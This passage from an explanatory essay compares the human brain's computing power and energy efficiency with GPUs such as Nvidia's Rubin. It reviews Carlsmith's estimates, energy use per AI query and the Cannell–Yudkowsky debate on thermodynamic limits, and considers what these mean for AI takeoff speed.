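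Merkle checked his result in two other ways. He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. He also estimated that the retina performs 10¹⁰ additions a second and that the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

### How many FLOP a synaptic event is worth

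The most thorough study of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He started from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. This is at most a tenth of Merkle's count, mainly because Carlsmith gave weight to Lennie's energy budget.

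Turning events into FLOP requires a model of what each event does. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the simplest model just adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. A model that tracks how channels at the synapse open and close takes about 40, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 for further complications. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 to capture interactions between signals in the dendrites.

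The receiving neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire, and the computation this takes varies even more between models.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron, updated every millisecond | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for ion channels, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
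| Neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |

More detailed simulations of the brain can require far more computation. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take between 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on the subject thought the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

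Such figures can be far too high, as Carlsmith showed by applying the same method to a chip. NVIDIA's V100, a 2017 GPU, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ it actually performs. Neuroscientists may be making a similar mistake with neurons. In recordings from living brains, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, so modeling each cell may be unnecessary.

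### Carlsmith's four methods

Modelling the brain's parts is what Carlsmith called the mechanistic method, and he gave it the most weight. He compared it with three others.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Models of synapses and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Programs that do the job of one part of the brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's power and the Landauer bound | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
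| Communication | How much data the brain moves around | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method is attractive because it measures results. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the brain does the equivalent work and how much bigger the network would have to be to match human vision fully. Carlsmith admitted that his largest correction, a factor of 1,000, was "basically just pulled out of thin air". Depending on the guesses, the estimate for the whole brain ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

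Using the limit method, Carlsmith calculated that 20 watts at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP needed to match the brain corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, then matching it requires at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Reversible computation would break this assumption because it erases almost no bits, but the brain shows no sign of working reversibly. Even one molecule of ATP releases 25 *kT*, and counting one ATP per FLOP lowers the limit to about 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

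The communication method infers the brain's computing rate from how much data it moves. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves less data per second than a V100. If evolution balanced communication and computation about as well as NVIDIA's engineers did, the brain's computing rate should be no higher than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a different measure, the number of links in a network that a machine can follow per second. Treating each synaptic event as one link gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second for the brain. Supercomputers of the time performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they followed, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

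Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10 percent. He also gave probabilities for a narrower question, the least computation that could run a model with a working counterpart for every neuron and synapse:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
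|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

These are one careful non-specialist's judgements, and he warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. He puts at least half of the probability within two orders of magnitude of 10¹⁵, but a quarter above 10¹⁷.

### The brain and a 2026 chip

NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to a table from Wccftech. The vendor blog post *NVIDIA Rubin Platform* cites unofficial reports that the chip draws 2.3 kilowatts. At that power, it would perform 7.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. Eight-bit precision seems ample for imitating synapses, since a synapse's strength holds about 5 bits of information or less, according to the estimates Carlsmith collected.

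The last column of the table assumes that Rubin, like the H100, achieves only about a fifth of its rated efficiency once the rest of the data centre and idle arithmetic units are taken into account.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Rubin at its peak | Rubin in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 15 times ahead | 3 times ahead |
| Middle: 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 times behind | 33 times behind |
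| High: 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 660 times behind | 3,300 times behind |
| Extreme: 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 million times behind | 33 million times behind |

At its peak, the chip matches the brain's operations per joule if the brain runs at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the rate the chip reaches in practice, it matches the brain only if the brain runs at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, work that the brain does on 20 watts would in practice take such chips about 660 watts of electricity.

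Using 16-bit numbers instead would cut Rubin's estimated efficiency to about a quarter. Using the 1.8-kilowatt power draw given in earlier reports would raise it by about 25%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

A more serious problem is that the low and middle estimates count only synapses that have just received a spike. A brain automatically saves energy on silent synapses, but a GPU is built to multiply whole grids of numbers, including zeros. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and at least 999 of every 1,000 updates would do nothing. So today's chips could be thousands of times less energy-efficient than the brain when running a direct copy of its network, even if the brain's useful work is only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Software that got the same results in a way that suits the chip would avoid the wasted updates.

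### Memory and data movement

Computation also requires memory, and there the comparison looks quite different. If each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses stores 5 bits, the brain holds 60 to 600 trillion bytes. One Rubin has 288 billion bytes of fast memory.

Rubin can read that memory at 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had announced 22 trillion and later lowered the figure without comment. The link to other chips carries 3 trillion bytes per second. The table compares these figures with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's memory and with estimates of its communication that Carlsmith got from Christiano and did not check. The row for stored strengths assumes that every synaptic event "reads" the 5 bits at that synapse.

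| | Brain | One Rubin | More per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, in bytes | 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | brain, by 25,000 to 250,000 |
| Reading stored strengths, bytes per second | 6 × 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | brain, by 40 to 4,000 |
| Signals to nearby parts, bytes per second | 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | chip, by 2 |
| Signals to distant parts, bytes per second | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² | chip, by 26 |

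The brain's great advantage is in storage. Matching its storage would take 220 to 2,200 Rubins, which would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts at full power. Those chips would have thousands of times the arithmetic capacity that the middle estimate requires, so most of that capacity would go unused unless many copies of the mind shared the same stored numbers, as in Cannell's example of the thousand GPUs.

The size of that advantage is uncertain, because nobody knows how much a synapse stores. Carlsmith cites one estimate of only a quarter of a bit. At that figure, the contents of 10¹⁴ synapses would fit in the memory of 11 Rubin GPUs.

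The two middle rows of the table seem to conflict because they measure different things. The brain sends few signals, and each one uses connection strengths already stored where it arrives. A chip stores its numbers away from its arithmetic units and has to move them there first, so its high bandwidth largely makes up for a separation that the brain doesn't have.

Following links through a large, irregular network is also hard for computers. In November 2014, the fastest machine on a test of this task was a supercomputer called Sequoia, which followed 2.3 × 10¹³ links a second, within AI Impacts' range for the brain. Sequoia drew about 8 megawatts, so even at the low end of that range the brain was some 300,000 times more energy-efficient. The test is harsh on computers because it uses random networks, while many of the brain's connections are short and local.

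### Whether a FLOP and a synaptic event are comparable

One commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a contest to criticise Cannell's essay, argued that FLOP/s and synaptic events are "fundamentally incomparable". The claim that a machine performs a million FLOP/s has an exact, testable meaning: given a million pairs of numbers, the machine returns a million sums or products a second later. A count of synaptic events describes activity inside a brain and can't be tested this way, because nobody can give a brain a million pairs of numbers.

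The brain is very inefficient at literal multiplication. The commenter supposed that a person needs minutes to multiply two long decimals, a rate below 0.008 FLOP/s. At two minutes and 20 watts, one multiplication uses 2,400 joules, about 80 times what ENIAC used for an addition in 1945. A Rubin at its peak does about 2 × 10¹⁶ multiplications with the same energy. It would be hasty to conclude from this that a pocket calculator is a greater mind than a mathematician, or to conclude from a count of synapses that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

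The doubt is as old as Merkle's estimate. In June 1989, in the online exchange *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, Thomas Donaldson told Merkle that a tenfold error would be trivial compared with the question of what the number meant.

Carlsmith largely agreed with the objection and designed his study not to depend on an exchange rate. In his summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. An engineer can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do what the steel does, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge. The minimum may be much lower, since the steel bridge may be badly designed.

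The estimates therefore give an upper limit on the energy an artificial mind needs for arithmetic, but no lower limit. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain does, a Rubin running the right program needs at most 33 times the brain's power for the arithmetic. A more efficient program might need a hundredth of the operations, and the chip would then use less power than the brain. So the table can't show that machines must be less efficient than brains.

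Comparing energy per task avoids the conversion. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes dividing a system's power by its weighted score on a set of tasks. The difficulty is then choosing the tasks and weights, since a test of only long multiplication would favour the chip by a factor of trillions. But a buyer of computing power usually has particular tasks in mind, and the energy those tasks use can be measured.

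### Running a mind and training one

A trained AI model at work corresponds to an adult who is awake and thinking, while training corresponds to growing up, evolution, or some of each. People often compare the energy used to train a model with the 20 watts an adult brain uses, but the training figure is a total in joules and the brain figure is a rate, and they describe different stages of a mind's life.

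Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. In an example from Carlsmith's summary, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, and a whole body averaging 100 watts uses 17.5. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule that an H100 achieves in practice, that is about 35 gigawatt-hours, equal to the twenty-year energy use of 10,000 brains or 2,000 bodies. At the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 6 × 10²³ operations in twenty years. Training the model therefore took about 60 times as many operations, and the hardware used about 170 times as much energy per operation.

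However, training happens once and any number of copies can then use the result, whereas an upbringing produces only one adult. If 10,000 copies each did a person's work, the training energy per copy would be no more than the energy that went into each person's brain. A newborn brain also already carries the results of evolution, while Llama 3 started from random numbers.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, mentioning twenty years of food and the 100 billion people who came before. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person use to answer the same question. He said AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

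Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Futurism called the remark tone-deaf and thought it showed contempt for people. *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay published in Kritik Bakış, noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently likened AI training to human evolution and everyday learning.

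These critics objected mainly to treating a childhood as a production cost. The accounting is also questionable, because children would need food even if nobody wanted them to answer questions. The energy used by 100 billion ancestors shouldn't be counted only on the human side, since language models learn from text that some of those people wrote. Altman's narrower point, that a trained model should be compared with a trained person, is right.

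### Energy per query and per task

In June 2025 Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. He didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated it, and the figure predates GPT-5. That August, Google reported measuring 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, including the energy used by idle machines and cooling.

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an NVIDIA blog post (Koparkar, 2026), cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. The last row of the table assumes that energy use rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

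| | Energy | Equivalent time for a 20-watt brain | Equivalent time for a 100-watt body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini prompt, median | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| ChatGPT query, average | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Agent task, at 15 times a query | 5 Wh | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

A person's brain uses 6.7 watt-hours during twenty minutes of drafting a letter, twenty times the energy of a ChatGPT query. For a fact the person could recall in a second, the query uses sixty times more energy than the brain. The brain uses 160 watt-hours over an eight-hour job, so an AI could use the energy of about 470 ordinary queries on the same job and match the brain's energy use.

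The agent figure is the least certain. Each step an agent takes adds to the text the model must process at the next step, so energy use can rise faster than the token count. Better hardware reduces the energy needed for the same work. Koparkar reports that racks of Rubin chips handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the previous generation. That is NVIDIA's own best case, and it is much larger than the improvement in arithmetic per joule because a system can also save a lot of energy by moving data more efficiently.

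Altman's claim holds for tasks that a model can do as well as a person, if the person would need more than a few minutes and checking the answer doesn't take just as long. But using AI doesn't necessarily save energy, because the person's brain still draws 20 watts while the model works, and the model's electricity use is added to that.

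## How close the brain is to the limits of efficiency

Comparing brains with today's chips shows which does more per joule, but not how much more efficient either could become. Estimates of how far the brain falls short of the best possible efficiency range from about tenfold to a hundred-billionfold. People who disagree are often measuring against different limits.

The *thermodynamic limit* follows from the laws of physics alone. Erasing a bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which is called the Landauer bound. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, and a reversible computer could avoid nearly all erasure.

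The *conventional limit* applies to devices that turn all of a signal's energy into heat each time they use it, as neurons and ordinary transistors do. In such devices, a reliable bit takes around 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

The *engineering limit* is the best efficiency that manufacturers can achieve at a given time. In current chips, a logic gate uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time it switches on and off. A brain can therefore be close to the conventional limit, far from the thermodynamic limit, and more efficient than anything engineers can currently build.

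### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the conventional limit. He estimates the energy needed to keep bits reliable, to do a synapse's arithmetic and to send signals along wires.

A conventional device uses an energy barrier to keep a 0 from turning into a 1. Heat makes particles jostle at random, and the chance that this carries a bit over a barrier of energy *E* is about

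error probability = e^(−E/kT)

The table gives the formula's results at room temperature, in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt.

| Barrier | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| 0.018 eV, the Landauer bound | 50% |
| 0.1 eV | 2% |
| 0.5 eV | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 eV | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With a barrier no higher than the Landauer bound, the bit is random. The transistors in a GPU switch around 10¹⁹ times a second in total, so even a 1 eV barrier would result in a couple of hundred errors a second. Cannell gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ for 1 eV. By this formula, that rate would require 1.5 eV, but the difference hardly affects his argument. A conventional device loses the barrier energy with every operation, so each reliable bit uses more than fifty times the Landauer bound.

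Synapses need much more than 1 eV because they are analog. In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and the number of ions that flow represents the product. That number varies at random by about its own square root, so *N* ions can represent only about √N distinct levels. Eight-bit precision, or 256 levels, therefore takes about 65,000 ions. At just under 0.1 eV per ion, each synaptic event uses roughly 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

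Two other estimates support this figure. Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget implies that about 400,000 ions enter the receiving cell for each packet of transmitter, which is within a factor of ten of Cannell's number. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip works out to 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for an 8-bit operation, almost the same as Cannell's estimate for a synapse.

The weak point is the choice of 8 bits of precision per synapse. Each bit removed cuts the number of ions needed by a factor of four, so a 5-bit synapse would need only about 1,000 ions and a sixty-fourth of the energy. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits. He chose 8 partly because artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well, and he points out that the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

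Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses about 1 eV, so moving it a millimetre uses about 10⁻¹³ joules, or a tenth of that at lower voltage and reliability. Real chip wires use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, which would use about a watt at 10 bits a second.

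Ten bits a second looks too high for a synapse, because Cannell puts the average synapse's activity at once every two seconds, so each spike would have to carry 20 bits. At one or two bits per spike, the minimum power for the wiring falls to a tenth of a watt or less. His minimum for the whole brain is still between about 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he allows for its actual use.

### Yudkowsky's half a million

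Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that AI is likely to cause human extinction, gave a very different estimate in 2021, calling the brain "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit" (quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell, 2023). He attributed the inefficiency to neurons having to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of membrane after a spike. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the protein that makes ATP, which may be close to 100 percent efficient and has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve.

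In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money to anyone who examined Cannell's technical claims in depth. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how a synapse that uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules for each signal, and then thousands of ions, could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse doesn't just pass on one bit but also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that an analog device needs many ions to do this precisely.

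That explains the ions only if the device has to be analog. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, points out that a digital device could multiply the same two 8-bit numbers. It would have to erase at most the 16 input bits, which takes 0.32 eV at 0.02 eV per bit. Cannell objected that this ignores the energy needed for reliability and for the wiring inside any real multiplier.

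The table compares these minimums with the roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules that a synaptic event uses in the brain.

| Standard of comparison | Energy for one 8-bit multiplication | The brain's synaptic event uses |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic limit, from DaemonicSigil's figure | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 200,000 times as much |
| Conventional limit, from Cannell's figure | 10⁻¹⁵ J | 10 times as much |
| NVIDIA's Rubin chip at its peak | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | a thirteenth as much |

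Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is about right for the thermodynamic limit, which is the one he named, and Cannell's factor of ten is about right for the conventional limit. Including the brain's upkeep makes the brain look less efficient in every comparison. Dividing its full 20 watts among 10¹⁴ events a second gives 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, which is 4 million times the thermodynamic minimum, 200 times the conventional minimum and slightly more than Rubin uses.

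Cannell argued that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computing, because the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant in a comparison with a reversible computer. But that energy is relevant to such a comparison, because an inefficient way of sending signals can keep the brain far from the thermodynamic limit.

Two physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed also thought the brain was far from that limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel gives the example of cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. He adds that useful computers are also nowhere near the Landauer bound, and that reaching it looks like an extraordinarily hard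 engineering problem. The large gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limit is therefore poor evidence that anyone will soon build something much more efficient.

### Whether a bit's energy has to be lost

To get 1 eV per bit, Cannell assumes that a device loses all of the barrier's energy each time it erases a bit. DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require this loss, because the device can recover most of that energy.

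The procedure is a version of the bead erasure described earlier. After lowering the barrier between the two dips, the device slowly raises the right-hand one. The particle moves to the left dip while the difference in height is still small, and raising the empty dip the rest of the way takes no energy. Raising it higher makes errors rarer, so the chance of error can be tiny while the average heat stays close to the Landauer bound.

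Cannell replied that reliably raising or lowering a barrier itself uses about 1 eV. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit's value, so its movement creates no information to erase.

Both sides had cited Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher. Cannell quoted him as saying that any reliable, irreversible device must lose about 1 eV per operation at room temperature. Frank then explained, in the comments on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that he had been talking about conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. More complicated procedures can in theory get closer to the Landauer bound, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy that the controls use.

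Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) found that reliable erasure uses far more energy than the Landauer bound if the controls go through a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards. The energy grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They recommend sequences that differ in reverse, as DaemonicSigil's does. The figure of 1 eV per bit therefore applies to conventional devices and is not a limit set by physics.

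### How much energy a wire has to lose

The tile model of wires is more doubtful, because its critics dispute it even for conventional hardware. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, explains the objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. One nanometre of wire never holds a 1 while the next holds a 0, so the wire doesn't have to copy the bit 100,000 times and erase the old values.

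A wire loses the energy needed to charge it, ½*CV*². At 1 volt this is about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, the same as Cannell's figure. The two models differ at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, the energy falls to a tenth of its 1-volt value in Cannell's tile model, but to a hundredth in the charging formula.

Chip wires run at about 500 millivolts or more because ordinary transistors leak too much at lower voltages. The wire itself needs much less. Byrnes calculates that 0.7 millivolts would be about twenty times the thermal noise in a typical wire, which is enough for a clear signal. Since the loss depends on the square of the voltage, wires at 0.7 millivolts would use about half a million times less energy. (That this is also Yudkowsky's number is a coincidence.)

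Engineers would need either a switch that works at about a millivolt or a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor. Researchers have proposed several designs, including mechanical relays and stacks of crystals that turn voltage into pressure and back. An IBM group worked on the crystal design but seems to have given up. Byrnes thinks at least some of these ideas are physically sound, but he isn't counting on a commercial chip.

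A commenter called spxtr tested Cannell's figure against an ordinary product, a rigid coaxial cable. The calculation, which appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, starts with 1 watt of signal at 5 GHz entering 100 metres of cable. The maker's figure for signal loss is 10.9 decibels, so about 0.08 watts come out and 0.92 turn into heat. (The original has 0.094 watts coming out, a slip that barely changes the result.) Claude Shannon's formula gives the most information the cable can carry:

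capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

With thermal noise at 100°C, the cable's capacity at Shannon's limit is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10⁻¹⁴. Making the noise ten or a hundred times stronger hardly changes the result. The energy figure is a theoretical minimum for that cable, since real equipment at each end would not reach Shannon's limit.

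In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell regretted having called his wire energy "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between energy and size that applies to densely packed nanoscale devices, which excludes coaxial cable because it is far too thick to use on a chip. He also thought it significant that evolution and engineers had separately arrived at the same trade-off with very different materials. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre and myelinated axons about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which he considered very similar to the copper wires on chips. Byrnes attributes the agreement between the tile model and real chips to coincidence.

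Another commenter traced the tile model to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. Those papers describe a processor packed so tightly that its wires are barely longer than its switches, and they use the ordinary charging formula for longer wires. That seems to rule out Cannell's model for most of the wiring in a chip.

Shorter wires would save energy too. Cannell limits his claim to a computer of the brain's size and accepts that a smaller one could be more efficient, but he argues that heat prevents much shrinking. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 900°C. That figure applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, but a commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that brains and chips lose heat by touching something cooler. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be about as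 small as they can get, a limit that doesn't apply to electronic parts.

### What Cannell conceded

Cannell's main reply to his critics was that he had been discussing conventional computers all along. *Brain Efficiency* says so in several places, and he never denied that a reversible machine could beat the brain. But he often shortened the claim to say that the brain is near "thermodynamic efficiency limits", which sounds like a law of nature. When a commenter called this misleading, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

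Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil won $150 each. Erdil had pressed both sides to identify exactly where they disagreed. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, chose the winners for their new and substantial arguments, not for being right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's theory, but the debate made him much more sceptical, and he now says the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still finds many of Cannell's points about hardware trade-offs sensible.

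This undermines the synapse calculation less than the wire calculation. If the wires could use far less energy, synapses would mainly determine the conventional limit for the whole brain, at 0.1 to 1 watt for 8-bit precision. Ten watts would then be 10 to 100 times the minimum.

### Two estimates ten orders of magnitude apart

Estimates of how close the brain is to the Landauer bound can differ widely. Sandberg made two in the same essay, one placing the brain within a factor of 17 of the bound and the other a factor of about a hundred billion away.

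For the closer estimate, Sandberg divided 20 watts by the Landauer bound and split the result among 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Each synapse would have enough energy for about 20 million bit erasures a second. Simulating a small piece of a neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. If a synapse does equivalent work, and each FLOP erases one bit, the brain uses only 17 times the minimum energy. Sandberg's value for the Landauer bound is less than half the correct one at body temperature, and correcting it reduces the factor to about 7.

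The other estimate starts from how much information the brain loses. A network of neurons loses information when different patterns of activity can lead to the same later one, because the earlier pattern then can't be determined from the later one. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf studied simulated networks of very simple neurons, and Sandberg uses their results to put the loss at about one bit per neuron per spike. With 10¹¹ neurons that each fire once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. At the Landauer bound, that would take a few ten-billionths of a watt.

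Sandberg's two estimates differ only in what he counts. The one that puts the brain closer to the limit is based on 8,000 synapses per neuron, each performing 1.2 million operations a second, and the other on one bit per neuron per second. The first count is about 10¹⁰ times larger (8,000 × 1.2 million), which is the ratio between the two results.

Neither count is a good measure of what the brain has to do. A detailed simulation includes every ion current, which may not matter to the computation. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron needs 13 FLOP for each millisecond of activity instead of 1,200, and using it would move the brain roughly a hundred times further from the bound. The information-loss estimate undercounts, because it leaves out any intermediate results that the brain erases between one pattern and the next. Sandberg calls it a very weak bound. Nobody yet knows what the brain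 computes, so nobody can give a firm figure for its efficiency.

### From efficient brains to slow progress in AI

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because it might affect the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If hardware could be a million times more efficient than the brain, chips could still improve a millionfold after matching it. In *Brain Efficiency* he equates this with perhaps two decades of normal progress, which AI might make much faster by speeding up the research. If the brain is near the limit, AI that matches its efficiency will have used up most of the possible gains, and takeoff will be slower.

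Two decades is optimistic. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, and chip efficiency now doubles every two to three years, so the gain would take 40 to 60 years at that rate. Cannell expects even the "slower" progress to be transformative and to lead to a technological singularity around 2048.

The argument assumes that AI will match the brain's ability and its efficiency at about the same time. But a machine could do everything a person does while drawing 2 kilowatts, and its hardware could then become a hundred times more efficient before it reached the brain's 20 watts. The efficiency gains would be used up by the time AI reached human level only if AI had to wait for them, which it would have to do only if electricity were scarce or expensive.

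In the comments on the prize announcement, Byrnes argued that even if an AI as capable as a person drew a thousand times the brain's power, its electricity would cost well below his local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour. Cannell largely agreed but replied that all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. This would limit the number of machines without limiting how capable each one is.

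A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains and computers with birds and planes. Even if a bird flies further on the same energy, a plane gets from New York to London sooner. Likewise, a company could build an AI the size of a factory, though no animal could carry or feed a brain that large. Cannell accepts that AI will surpass people through scale, speed and power rather than energy efficiency.

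Better software is another way round the limit, because a program that needs fewer operations uses less energy on the same chip. Cannell argues that the brain's software must be efficient too, since the same evolutionary process shaped both it and the hardware, and he points out that people recognise objects in close to the fewest possible steps. He admits this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. Vision is also a favourable example, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve it. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people differ far more in how well they reason than in how much energy their brains use. Cannell attributes much of the variation in reasoning to what people have learned.

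Unconventional hardware, such as superconducting or optical wires, low-voltage switches and reversible logic, could bypass the conventional limit. Byrnes adds brain tissue grown in vats, with better cooling than a skull allows. Cannell considers most of these technologies too distant to matter in the near future, and progress so far supports him. But AI that could outperform human engineers might develop them sooner, so assuming they will remain unavailable is already close to assuming a slow takeoff.

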